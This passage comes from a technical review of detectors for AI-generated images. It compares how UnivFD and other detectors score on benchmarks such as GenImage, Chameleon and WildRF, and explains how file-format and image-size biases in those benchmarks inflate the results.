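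### Why the probe succeeded in 2023 and failed in 2026

Willi and colleagues also trained a probe on ProGAN images, as Ojha and colleagues had done, and tested it on images from newer generators. The next table gives the mAP of their CLIP probes for each combination of training and test data. SynthBuster+ pairs photographs from RAISE, a collection of uncompressed camera images, with images from 13 generators, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v5 and FLUX. CNNSpot is Willi and colleagues' name for the ProGAN training images and 21 older test sets. The last row is for a detector that Jeongsoo Park and Andrew Owens trained on 2.7 million photographs and 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators.

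| Training data | SynthCLIC | SynthBuster+ | CNNSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCLIC | 92% | 79% | 42% |
| SynthBuster+ | 61% | 100% | 67% |
| CNNSpot (ProGAN) | 52% | 50% | 96% |
| All three | 87% | 98% | 88% |
| Park and Owens's 4,803 generators | 87% | 91% | 97% |

The 2023 paper's result holds up on the diffusion and DALL-E mini images it tested. All eight of those sets are among the 21 in CNNSpot, and Willi and colleagues' ProGAN probe had an AP of 98% to 100% on LDM, Glide and DALL-E mini, and 90% on Guided. They had trained it on only 1,000 photographs and 1,000 ProGAN images. The probe's near-random results are on newer sets, which the 2023 paper did not test.

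#### Reversed rankings

An average of 50% hides large differences between generators. For the ProGAN probe on SynthBuster+, AP was 76% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 73% on DALL-E 2, but 31% on DALL-E 3, 32% on FLUX dev and 33% on Imagen 3. For a large set with equal numbers of photographs and generated images, the lowest possible AP is about 31%, which occurs when every photograph scores higher than every generated image. With n of each, the precision at the k-th generated image is then k/(n + k), and the average of these values approaches 1 − ln 2 as n grows. The probe therefore separated DALL-E 3's images from photographs almost perfectly, but scored the photographs as more likely to be generated.

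A likely reason is that the probe had learned to associate generated images with poor quality. The CNNSpot images it scored highest were low-resolution GAN pictures with visible flaws. Willi and colleagues found that the ProGAN probe gave more weight than the SynthCLIC probe to cues for image processing and compression, and less to photographic and optical cues. Ojha and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that the LDM images closest to ProGAN's looked less realistic than other LDM images. Images from FLUX or DALL-E 3 often look cleaner than an ordinary photograph, so a probe that relies on flaws would detect more of them in the photograph.

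The opposite mistake also occurs. The SynthCLIC probe, trained on polished images, had an AP of 33% on LDM's images from the 2023 test. In a different benchmark, it had a mAP of 87% on six latent diffusion models, the same type of generator as LDM. Willi and colleagues describe the failure as poor transfer between generator families, but LDM and Stable Diffusion 3 are both latent diffusion models. Image quality and style seem to matter at least as much as the family.

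#### Different photographs

The result also varies with the choice of real photographs. On Glide, the ProGAN probe had an AP of 98% when the real images came from LAION, as in 2023, and 70% when they came from RAISE. On FLUX dev, its AP was 32% with RAISE photographs and 47% with those of SynthCLIC. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the photographs, because the generated images also differ, having been made from prompts that describe the photographs. Willi and colleagues built SynthCLIC partly because they found many RAISE pictures too bright and of rather low quality, which would make a probe that associates flaws with generation more likely to classify them as generated.

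#### Cropping and resizing

UnivFD's crop covers most of a 256-pixel image from the 2023 test, but only a small area of a DALL-E 3 or Firefly image, which is 1,000 to 2,000 pixels wide. The crop keeps that area in full detail, whereas CLIP's own preprocessing, which Willi and colleagues use, shrinks the picture to 336 pixels.

Cozzolino and colleagues showed how much this can matter by testing UnivFD on original files and on copies that they had randomly cropped, resized to 200 pixels and compressed. The table lists their results next to those of the 2026 probe.

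| Generator | UnivFD, original files (AUROC) | UnivFD, altered copies (AUROC) | Willi and colleagues' ProGAN probe (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | 97.5% | 52.9% | 57% |
| DALL-E 2 | 95.2% | 63.2% | 73% |
| SDXL | 85.1% | 61.8% | 63% |
| Midjourney v5 | 66.2% | 40.6% | 35% |
| DALL-E 3 | 36.4% | 41.7% | 31% |

On Firefly, DALL-E 2 and SDXL, UnivFD did well with the original pixels and much worse with the altered copies, where its results resemble those of the 2026 probe. Much of the evidence for these generators must have been in the fine detail that resizing removes. Cropping does not explain the poor result on DALL-E 3, where UnivFD usually rated real images as more likely to be fake than generated ones, even with the original files. That result dates from 2023, so the method's failure on some new generators was visible within a year of its publication.

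#### Training images

The two probes were also trained on different images. Ojha and colleagues used 720,000 and blurred or compressed many of them, while Willi and colleagues used 2,000 and altered none. The number of images probably made little difference, since 2,000 were enough to reproduce the results on LDM and Glide. The choice of photographs and the altered copies did affect the results in Cozzolino and colleagues' experiments. They trained their detector on four combinations of photographs and generators, with 10,000 images of each kind, and measured the AUROC on the four commercial tools.

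| Photographs | Generator | Without altered copies | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | ProGAN | 44.7% | 67.5% |
| LSUN | LDM | 65.6% | 80.3% |
| COCO | ProGAN | 65.6% | 82.3% |
| COCO | LDM | 80.5% | 87.0% |

The first row, without altered copies, has nearly the same setup as the 2026 probe, and the result is just as poor. Replacing the LSUN photographs with COCO ones raised the AUROC by 21 points, and adding altered copies raised it by another 17. The generator was ProGAN throughout, so training only on ProGAN doesn't rule out detecting images from commercial generators, provided the training photographs are varied enough. Cozzolino and colleagues point out that LSUN covers only a few categories, and that its images all have the same size and mostly the same compression quality, which a detector can mistake for signs of a real photograph.

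Training on several sources works better than training on any one of them. Willi and colleagues' probe trained on all three datasets reached at least 87% on each, and 93% on a separate benchmark of 21 generators, where the ProGAN probe reached 66%. All these probes use the same frozen features, so CLIP's vectors contain enough information to recognise both old and new generators, but a probe trained on one generator uses only the part that works on similar images. SynthCLIC was the hardest of the three sets even for Park and Owens's detector, which was trained on thousands of generators and reached 87% there.

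## The GenImage benchmark and its file-format bias

UnivFD's own test includes no images from Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. *GenImage*, a benchmark that a team at Huawei released in the same year, covers both and has become a second standard test for detectors.

GenImage's real images are the 1,331,167 photographs of ImageNet, sorted into 1,000 classes. Eight generators made 1,350,000 images of the same classes. Most of the text-to-image models received the prompt "photo of" followed by the class name, translated into Chinese for Wukong, a model trained on Chinese data. BigGAN and ADM took the class label directly. Each generator has its own subset, usually with 162 training images and 6 test images per class, and no photograph appears in more than one subset.

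The team trained a ResNet-50 on each subset in turn and tested it on all eight. Accuracy was above 98.5% when training and test images came from the same generator, and often close to 50% otherwise. Training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave the best average, 72.1%, so researchers usually train on that subset and report the mean over all eight.

This mean makes detectors that recognise only one type of image look better than they are. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the same model as 1.4 with more training steps, and a ResNet-50 trained on 1.4 also scored 98.2% on Wukong. A detector that recognised only these three generators and called every other image real would average 68.75%. F3Net, a detector designed for manipulated faces, did almost exactly this, scoring 99.9% on each of the three and between 49.9% and 50.1% on the other five, for an average of 68.7%.

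### UnivFD trained on Stable Diffusion images

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) retrained UnivFD and the 2020 detector on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset. The table gives both detectors' balanced accuracy.

| Generator | Image width | 2020 detector | UnivFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 512 pixels | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 pixels | 99.6% | 95.8% |
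| Wukong | 512 pixels | 98.5% | 92.6% |
| Glide | 256 pixels | 52.2% | 84.2% |
| BigGAN | 128 pixels | 53.0% | 83.9% |
| Midjourney v5 | 1,024 pixels | 61.0% | 79.5% |
| VQDM | 256 pixels | 50.1% | 64.4% |
| ADM | 256 pixels | 50.7% | 57.1% |
| Mean | | 70.6% | 81.7% |

UnivFD is slightly worse than the 2020 detector on the three similar generators and much better on the other five, where it averages 73.8% against 53.4%. In 2023 it was already weak on ADM, which Ojha and colleagues called Guided. Training on a diffusion model did not fix this, and the retrained probe recognises BigGAN, a GAN, far better than it recognises ADM.

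Other groups got different results from the same kind of retraining. In the calibration study, Yang and colleagues measured a mean of 77.05% for UnivFD, with 61.40% on BigGAN. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists a mean of 79.5%, with 57.7% on BigGAN and 91.5% on Midjourney. BigGAN's images are smaller than the encoder's 224-pixel square input, so a program has to enlarge them or add a border. That choice may explain part of the 26-point spread on BigGAN.

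### Photographs in JPEG, generated images in PNG

GenImage's photographs and generated images also differ in file format. JPEG saves space by cutting an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describing each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounding the strength of each pattern. The rounding is coarsest for the finest patterns, so it removes some detail and leaves faint edges between blocks. A quality factor of up to 100 sets how coarse the rounding is.

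ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files, most with a quality factor of 96, while GenImage's generated images are PNG files, a lossless format. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) suspected that detectors trained on GenImage had partly learned to detect JPEG compression. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) traces similar problems in image forensics back to at least 2013, when researchers noticed that the original and doctored photographs in a dataset had different JPEG quality factors.

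Grommelt and colleagues reproduced the GenImage team's ResNet-50 results, then compressed the test images. At a quality factor of 95, which hardly changes how a picture looks, accuracy averaged only 53.91% over all combinations of training and test generators. The detectors still recognised photographs correctly but classified most generated images as real.

To rule out the possibility that compression had simply erased the generators' traces, the researchers ran a second test on photographs alone, using uncompressed portraits from the FFHQ collection. The detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.45% of them as real. This rose to 94.84% after compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. Photographs have no generator traces to lose, so compression itself must have pushed the scores towards "real".

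#### Image size

The real and generated images in GenImage also differ in size. Each generator produces square images of one fixed size, while ImageNet's photographs vary and are typically around 450 pixels wide. A ResNet-50 usually receives images resized to 224 pixels, which shrinks a typical photograph by half but barely changes a 256-pixel Glide image. The network can detect this difference in shrinking.

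Grommelt and colleagues tested detectors for this effect on photographs of many sizes, after removing the difference in compression. The detectors made more mistakes on photographs about the same size as the generated images in their training data. The one trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images mostly failed on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels, and the one trained on Midjourney did worse on large photographs. UnivFD's fixed crop avoids the cue left by shrinking images, but it covers more of a small picture, so size can still affect what the encoder receives.

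### The corrected training set

Grommelt and colleagues built a training set without these differences. They kept only photographs with a quality factor of 96 and compressed the generated images to the same quality. The photographs also had to be between 450 and 550 pixels in both height and width, to match the three generators that produce 512-pixel images. Every class had equal numbers of real and generated images. These restrictions cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

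The table shows mean accuracy on the eight GenImage test sets, averaged over detectors trained on each of the three 512-pixel generators. Swin-T is a transformer network for images.

| Network | Original training set | Corrected training set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.68% | 82.74% | +11.06 points |
| Swin-T | 74.09% | 85.83% | +11.74 points |

Grommelt and colleagues expected that removing a shortcut common to all eight subsets would worsen transfer between them. Instead, equalising the compression improved transfer slightly, and most of the gain came after they also matched the image sizes. One of their explanations is that a network without the shortcut has to learn traces of generation, which also survive compression and resizing better. They also suggest that diffusion models trained on JPEG photographs reproduce JPEG's traces. A biased detector would then learn to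 tell real compression from these reproductions, which may not help it with other generators.

Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points of accuracy when tested on Wukong. Both generators produce 512-pixel images, so part of the earlier success on Wukong probably came from the size cue.

The real and generated images in the corrected set still differ in other ways. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's photographs, while the real images come from ImageNet, so a detector could learn to distinguish the styles of the two collections. The experiment also tested only networks trained end to end, so it doesn't show how much the bias affects UnivFD.

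### The bias in UnivFD's own test

The eight test sets that Ojha and colleagues added in 2023 have the same bias. According to Grommelt and colleagues, the photographs in these sets are JPEG files of various sizes, while the generated images are 256-pixel PNG files. The eleven older sets are less affected because Wang and colleagues resized the photographs to 256 pixels and saved them as PNG files. But most of those photographs had been JPEG files, so they still contain traces of JPEG compression.

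Grommelt and colleagues point out that randomly compressing images during training, as UnivFD does, doesn't fully remove the cue, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the generated images only once.

File format can also have a large effect on other detectors' results. DIRE, a 2023 detector, measures how closely a diffusion model can reconstruct an image. According to *RIGID* (2024), DIRE's excellent published results arose because its developers had saved photographs as JPEG and generated images as PNG. In their work on ZED, Cozzolino and colleagues tested both DIRE and UnivFD on six generators, with photographs from either COCO, whose files are JPEG, or RAISE, whose files are uncompressed. The table gives the AUROC.

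| Generator | DIRE, COCO | DIRE, RAISE | UnivFD, COCO | UnivFD, RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glide | 99.9% | 42.9% | 88.8% | 72.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.9% | 37.6% | 97.9% | 87.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 99.3% | 35.5% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| SDXL | 99.5% | 47.1% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| DALL-E 2 | 99.9% | 44.7% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| DALL-E 3 | 99.9% | 47.6% | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Mean | 99.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% | 77.8% |

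DIRE goes from almost perfect to worse than chance on every generator when the photographs are uncompressed. UnivFD's mean falls by 11 points, but by only about 3 if DALL-E 3 is excluded, and UnivFD does better with RAISE photographs on Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. This is evidence that UnivFD doesn't rely mainly on JPEG traces, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because the generated images also differ between the two sources. For example, the Stable Diffusion 1.4 images are 256 pixels wide in the COCO set and 512 in the RAISE set.

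Part of UnivFD's high score in 2023 may still have come from compression. In the same study, its average AUROC was highest, at 96.3%, on the sets with LAION photographs. Those photographs are JPEG files, and they supplied the real images for seven of the eight newer sets in 2023.

### Making generated images from the photographs

Discarding files that don't match leaves less training data. A more thorough solution is to make each generated image from a photograph, so that the two have the same subject, size and processing. For *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024), Ojha, Lee and two colleagues passed photographs through the encoder and decoder of a latent diffusion model, without any diffusion steps. The copies look almost identical to the originals but carry the decoder's traces. The team also trained a detector on textures drawn by a computer graphics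 program in place of photographs, to show that the difference between the two classes matters more than the content of the images.

#### B-Free

Guillaro and colleagues' method, B-Free, also uses the diffusion steps. A version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 designed for inpainting (filling in part of a picture) redraws each of 51,517 COCO photographs, using the photograph as a guide. B-Free then adds versions in which the model has replaced an object, and restores the original background in some of them. This produces 309,102 generated images.

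The researchers used the images to fine-tune DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without captions. They also trained the same network on other kinds of generated images and compared the results on ten test sets:

| Generated images used in training | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Made from captions of the photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Photographs passed through encoder and decoder | 94.6% | 80.7% |
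| Photographs redrawn with diffusion steps | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| Redrawn, with all the inpainted versions | 99.3% | 96.4% |

The first three versions rank images about equally well, but the two that learned from copies of the photographs are about 19 points more accurate than the one that learned from captions. Closer matching therefore mainly moved the scores to the correct side of the default threshold. Calibration has a similar effect after training, but it needs sample images from the source, and B-Free does not.

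#### Dual Data Alignment

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that the decoder's copies of photographs differ from the originals even when they show exactly the same scene. JPEG compression has removed some of the finest detail from the photographs, and the decoder puts fine detail back, so the copies have more of it. SAFE, a detector that uses frequency patterns, recognised 93% of such copies, but far fewer when Chen and colleagues erased a small band of the highest frequencies.

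Their method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), makes a generated image in three steps:

1. Pass a photograph through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.
2. Break the photograph and the copy down into wave patterns, as JPEG does. Replace the copy's patterns above a chosen frequency with those of the photograph.
3. Blend the result with the photograph, pixel by pixel.

The last step uses the formula

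x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_syn

where x_real is the photograph, x_syn is the image from step 2, and r is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum. If a pixel has the value 120 in the photograph and 130 in the copy, and r is 0.3, the blended value is 127. The blend leaves only a weak version of the decoder's traces, and the detector has to find them without help from subject, size or sharpness.

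Chen and colleagues argue that B-Free still allows JPEG shortcuts, although Guillaro and colleagues designed it to avoid them and compress images at random during training. They also object that inpainting can alter the main object, so the real and generated images in a pair no longer show the same thing.

### UnivFD on recompressed GenImage images

Chen and colleagues tested detectors on a version of GenImage that they had corrected by compressing the generated images to JPEG quality 96. They used UnivFD's released weights, trained on ProGAN. For DDA, they adapted DINOv2 with small trainable layers, training only on COCO photographs and their DDA copies. They also trained the same network on copies that had gone through step 1 alone.

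| Generator | UnivFD, trained on ProGAN | Step 1 only | All three DDA steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 55.6% | 91.0% | 97.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 55.7% | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| Wukong | 61.1% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| Glide | 61.3% | 74.7% | 93.1% |
| BigGAN | 84.4% | 89.4% | 95.8% |
| Midjourney v5 | 55.1% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| VQDM | 76.9% | 84.2% | 94.6% |
| ADM | 62.5% | 82.7% | 94.3% |
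| Mean | 64.1% | 86.2% | 95.5% |

UnivFD's 64.1% is much lower than the 81.7% that Zhou and colleagues measured on the original files, but the gap doesn't measure the format bias because the two probes were trained on different images. Most of the gap comes from Stable Diffusion, and only Zhou and colleagues' probe was trained on its images. The other probe, trained on ProGAN, did better on VQDM and ADM, even though its test images were compressed.

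The second and third steps of DDA add 9 points to the mean. DDA also recognises BigGAN's images, although BigGAN has no decoder of the kind that DDA copies. Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector learned a trace of upsampling common to many generators. On the original files, DDA's results varied more between generators. Using its released weights, Zhou and colleagues measured a mean of 89.0%, with 71.9% on VQDM and 74.1% on BigGAN. They also measured a mean of 85.0% on four sets of online images.

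Chen and colleagues also built a test set, DDA-COCO, from COCO photographs and copies matched to them in frequency. UnivFD classified 99.2% of the photographs correctly but detected only 3.6% of the copies. The copies show scenes that a camera recorded, so they lack the polished look that a CLIP probe can detect in wholly generated pictures. The result shows that UnivFD can't detect the decoder's traces on their own, but it is weak evidence of how well UnivFD recognises pictures made from a prompt.

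### Both benchmarks near their ceiling

The best detectors now leave little room for improvement on either benchmark. On UniversalFakeDetect, the method in *When Detectors Forget Forensics* averages 97.3% after training only on ProGAN images, while the best earlier method in its comparison reached 94.6%. The newer method fine-tunes CLIP and uses a frozen copy of the encoder to find the main directions in which features vary, which mostly represent content. It then subtracts these directions from the fine-tuned features. Less than three points remain to be gained, and some test sets have only a few hundred images, so a one-point lead means little.

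Jiang and colleagues conclude that GenImage "no longer poses a substantial challenge" for current detectors. Nine of the 17 detectors in their comparison average above 90%, and the highest reaches 98.5%. Zhou and colleagues got 96.4% with only a linear probe on a newer encoder.

Some of these scores depend heavily on how researchers prepare the files and train the detectors. Jiang and colleagues list SAFE at 95.6% on GenImage, but Zhou and colleagues measured 83.6% after retraining it, and Chen and colleagues measured 50.3% using its released weights on the recompressed images. The three versions of SAFE may differ in their training data, so file format is not the only possible cause of the gap. The DDA scores in the table by Jiang and colleagues nearly match those Chen and colleagues report for the recompressed images, so the table probably mixes results from the original and recompressed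 files.

A high score on GenImage also doesn't reliably predict performance on newer generators. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors scoring 91% to 96% on GenImage fell to between 52% and 79% on images from seven recent models. Researchers still report results on the older benchmarks. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (November 2026), for example, uses GenImage and UniversalFakeDetect alongside newer test sets.

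## Images collected online and generators released since 2024

The generated images in UniversalFakeDetect and GenImage come straight from the generators, but someone checking a picture usually finds it on a website or social network, after other people have selected, edited, resized and compressed it. Zhou and colleagues tested detectors on four sets of images collected online and on two sets from mostly newer generators. For UnivFD, they retrained the linear probe on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset, so their results don't apply to the released version, which was trained on ProGAN images.

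### The four online sets

*A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Chameleon, a dataset whose generated images fool people. The team searched the art communities ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib with words suggested by GPT-4 and collected more than 150,000 generated images. They used the same words to collect over 20,000 photographs from Unsplash and similar sites. After discarding small, duplicate and unsuitable images, they hired 20 people to judge whether a camera could have taken each picture. Two people judged each generated image independently, and the team kept only the images that both took for real. The final set has 11,170 generated images and 14,863 photographs.

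Chameleon is therefore a harder test than a random sample of online images would be. Its generated images and photographs also differ in subject. People are the subject of 53% of the generated images and 25% of the photographs, while animals are the subject of 3% and 27%. A detector that tends to call portraits fake would score higher because of this difference. Yan and colleagues give the image sizes as 720p to 4K, but Jiang and colleagues measured averages of about 500 by 496 pixels for the photographs and 699 by 901 for the generated images, so the copies that researchers test on may be smaller than the originals.

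Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) collected the WildRF dataset, described in *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*, by searching Reddit, X and Facebook by hashtag. The real images came from posts with tags such as #nofilter and #streetphotography, and the generated ones from posts with tags such as #AIart and #midjourney. The training set has 1,200 images of each kind from Reddit. The test set has 750 of each kind from Reddit, 340 from X and 160 from Facebook. *Nearly Solved?* (2024) objects that many of WildRF's generated images are not photorealistic, so they poorly represent pictures made to deceive. Chameleon excludes images that are not photorealistic.

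AIGIBench, the benchmark in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), has 23 subsets, including SocialRF, with images from social media, and CommunityAI, with images from platforms where people share AI art. Chameleon's generated images come from the same kind of platform as CommunityAI's, and most detectors do about equally well on both sets.

### Missed images and false alarms

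For each detector and set, the table shows the share of photographs classified as real, followed by the share of generated images classified as fake. The last column shows the mean accuracy over all four sets. NPR is a 2024 detector that examines the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which upsampling alters. Effort retrains part of CLIP's image encoder while preserving the main directions of its feature space.

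| Detector | Chameleon | WildRF | CommunityAI | Mean, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 detector | 97.9% / 12.8% | 95.9% / 29.0% | 96.9% / 11.2% | 57.1% |
| NPR | 99.9% / 4.6% | 98.0% / 24.3% | 99.8% / 7.6% | 56.0% |
| UnivFD | 76.3% / 44.1% | 69.3% / 63.7% | 77.8% / 49.5% | 61.7% |
| Effort | 39.4% / 78.2% | 17.9% / 95.5% | 22.5% / 84.0% | 55.3% |
| DDA | 94.0% / 70.8% | 89.9% / 90.8% | 96.8% / 72.5% | 85.0% |

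UnivFD's balanced accuracy was 60.2% on Chameleon, 66.5% on WildRF and 63.6% on CommunityAI. The table omits the two SocialRF figures because they look like a copying mistake. For all eleven specialised detectors that Zhou and colleagues tested, the share of SocialRF's generated images caught is within 0.1 points of the detector's average accuracy on CommunityAI. The other SocialRF figure, 56.3% for UnivFD, may be the true average for that set, instead of the published 60.0%. Using 56.3% gives UnivFD the published mean of 61.7% over the four sets, while using 60.0% gives 62.6%. This check does not hold for all the other detectors, so the explanation remains a guess.

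NPR and the 2020 detector classify nearly every online image as real. NPR probably fails because processing on websites erases the pixel relationships it depends on. Cavia and colleagues tested this on StyleGAN images by compressing only the generated ones. At JPEG quality 90, NPR's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 50.1% and its AP from 99.8% to 43.0%. For a UnivFD probe trained without blur or compression, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 66.5%, but AP only from 98.5% to 90.3%. After compression, NPR no longer reliably ranked generated images above real ones, while much of UnivFD's loss in accuracy came from scores that had moved to the wrong side of the threshold.

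UnivFD's higher average accuracy doesn't make it more useful than NPR for searching a large collection. In a collection of 10,000 images like Chameleon's, 100 of them generated, UnivFD would flag about 44 of the generated images and 2,350 photographs, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. NPR would flag only about 5 of the 100 generated images, but it would also flag only about 10 photographs, so about a third of its flags would be correct.

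### Errors in both directions and the sink class

NPR gets photographs right because it labels unfamiliar images "real" by default. UnivFD wrongly flagged 24% of Chameleon's photographs and missed 56% of its generated images, so it does not share this default. Its probe uses a flat boundary in CLIP's feature space, placed where it best separates ImageNet photographs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. Photographs and generated images collected online fall on both sides of that boundary.

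However, a detector with a frozen encoder does not always make errors in both directions. Yan and colleagues tested three UnivFD probes on Chameleon, and the next table compares them with the probe from Zhou and colleagues.

| Generated images used in training | Source of the result | Photographs called real | Generated images called fake | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | Yan and colleagues | 97.8% | 3.2% | 50.5% |
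| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yan and colleagues | 41.1% | 75.0% | 58.0% |
| All eight GenImage generators | Yan and colleagues | 41.6% | 85.5% | 63.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Zhou and colleagues | 76.3% | 44.1% | 60.2% |

Yan and colleagues report a plain accuracy of 57.2% for the ProGAN probe on Chameleon, but a program that called every image real would score 57.1%. The table therefore uses balanced accuracy, calculated from the two error rates.

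The ProGAN probe classifies nearly all of Chameleon's images as real. A detector with a sink class makes the same errors, but the probe's features were not trained to detect fakes. One-sided errors are therefore not enough to show that a network has learned only a single trace.

On Chameleon, one of the two Stable Diffusion 1.4 probes tends to label images real and the other tends to label them fake. Their training or image preparation must have differed, because their means on GenImage also differed (73.3% and 81.7%). But they separate Chameleon's real and fake images about equally badly. Recall exceeds the false-positive rate by 16 points for the probe of Yan and colleagues and by 20 points for that of Zhou and colleagues, so the main difference is where the threshold falls. Yang and colleagues calibrated a similar probe on Chameleon and found that moving the threshold helped only a little.

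Training on seven more generators raised recall by about 10 points but left the false alarms almost unchanged, probably because all eight generators in GenImage share ImageNet as the source of real images. Unsplash's photographs are often more polished than ImageNet's, and a probe trained with only ImageNet's photographs as real examples may classify polished photographs as generated.

#### DDA

DDA is the exception among the specialised detectors, with a mean of 85.0%. Zhou and colleagues used its released weights, trained on photographs and matched copies of them, but retrained the other detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. The comparison is therefore unequal, but it suggests that matched training data helps. DDA could not learn to rely on a difference in size or file format that disappears online. Its different encoder, DINOv2, can't alone account for its lead, because a linear probe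 on DINOv2, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged only 63.6%. Probes on newer encoders do much better on the same sets, up to 94.0%.

### AIGIHolmes and AIGI-Now

AIGIHolmes takes its name from *AIGI-Holmes* (2025), a paper about a detector that outputs written explanations of its verdicts. The version that Zhou and colleagues used covers ten generators, including autoregressive models such as LlamaGen, VAR and Infinity, and diffusion models, such as FLUX, that use a transformer in place of Stable Diffusion 1.4's convolutional network.

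UnivFD averaged 78.4%. It scored between 86.8% and 92.5% on six of the generators, but only 59.7% on VAR and between 57.5% and 67.4% on three versions of Janus. The generator family does not predict these scores well, since LlamaGen (91.5%), Infinity (89.8%) and VAR are all autoregressive. NPR averaged slightly higher, at 79.4%, and also failed on Janus, scoring 49.5% on each version.

AIGI-Now, introduced in *Align, Don't Blend* (2025), covers four versions of FLUX and five commercial generators: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Nano Banana, Jimeng, Kling and MiniMax. Each generator has two subsets that separate the kinds of evidence a detector might use. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, describe how the subsets differ:

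- The pixel subset contains reconstructions that keep a picture's content and change only its pixel statistics. Real and generated images also have the same file format.
- The semantic subset contains pictures with implausible content, which GPT-4o helped to introduce. Heavy processing then removes the pixel traces, so a detector has to rely on what the picture shows.

The table gives average accuracy over the nine generators, calculated from the separate results that Zhou and colleagues report.

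| Detector | Pixel subset | Semantic subset |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 73.7% | 50.1% |
| UnivFD | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| DDA | 83.4% | 56.8% |

UnivFD averages 53.1% overall, barely above guessing, and its best result on any subset is 63.1%, on Kling's pixel images. NPR does very well on some pixel subsets, with 96.6% on GPT-4o, but is near chance on others, with 50.2% on FLUX-Pro. On the semantic subsets, NPR is at chance for every generator. DDA also loses most of its advantage on the semantic subsets, so its success on the four online sets doesn't extend to images this heavily processed.

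UnivFD scored 86.8% on FLUX images in AIGIHolmes, but 54.2% and 57.9% on AIGI-Now's two subsets of FLUX-dev images. Much of this gap probably comes from which photographs each benchmark uses and how it processes the files. If AIGIHolmes's real and generated images differ in format, as GenImage's do, a probe trained on GenImage could use the format to tell them apart.

Jiang and colleagues tested UnivFD on still newer generators, including FLUX.2, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2. It classified at least 98.5% of the photographs correctly but caught at most 2.7% of any generator's images, and none of the 245 from Nano Banana 2 or the 274 from GPT-Image 2. Its AP averaged 46.9%, slightly worse than random scores would give, so changing the threshold could not have fixed the problem. The paper is inconsistent about this probe's training data, referring to released weights in one passage and Stable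 Diffusion 1.4 in another, but the errors resemble those of the ProGAN probe on Chameleon.

### Why another study measured 86.6%

UnivFD did far better in the 2026 study by Yao and colleagues. They trained it on 2,000 photographs and 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3, then tested it on images from eight generators and from WildRF's three platforms. Its average accuracy was 86.56%, or 85.6% leaving out Stable Diffusion 3. Among the specialised detectors they retrained, it came second to their own, which reached 96.41%.

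#### Training data and image size

The training set was much smaller than GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset, but its real and generated images were better matched. Yao and colleagues used uncompressed photographs from Flickr2K, which are about 2,040 by 1,356 pixels, and cropped all images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The detector therefore could not use image size or JPEG compression, the two cues in GenImage, during training.

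The encoder may also have received different parts of each picture. Yao and colleagues say UnivFD shrinks its input, which would show the encoder the whole scene, whereas the 2023 code crops the image. They also describe the nearest-neighbour version, while Zhou and colleagues describe a linear layer. Either difference could have changed the result, and neither study measures their effects separately.

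#### Photographs in the test

The test photographs matter more to the comparison than any of this. Yao and colleagues reserved 300 Flickr2K photographs for testing and describe WildRF only as a source of generated images. They therefore appear to have measured their false-positive rate on photographs from the same collection as the training photographs.

The published accuracies put an upper limit on UnivFD's false alarms, if each test used these photographs and equal numbers of real and generated images. Its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3 was 96.33%, so it flagged at most 7.3% of the photographs, which would be the rate if all its errors were false alarms. Its accuracy on WildRF's Reddit images was 70.33%, which means that it caught only about 41% to 48% of the generated ones. On average over the three platforms, it caught about 62% to 69%.

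Zhou and colleagues' probe caught about the same share of WildRF's generated images, 63.7%. Its accuracy was much lower, mostly because it also flagged 31% of WildRF's photographs as generated.

Two other teams retrained UnivFD and tested it on WildRF with its own photographs:

| Training data | Photographs in the test | Accuracy on WildRF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image pictures and photographs (Jiang and colleagues) | WildRF | 58.4% |
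| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ImageNet (Zhou and colleagues) | WildRF | 66.5% |
| 1,200 generated and 1,200 real images from Reddit (Cavia and colleagues) | WildRF | 79.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and Flickr2K (Yao and colleagues) | Flickr2K | 80.8% |

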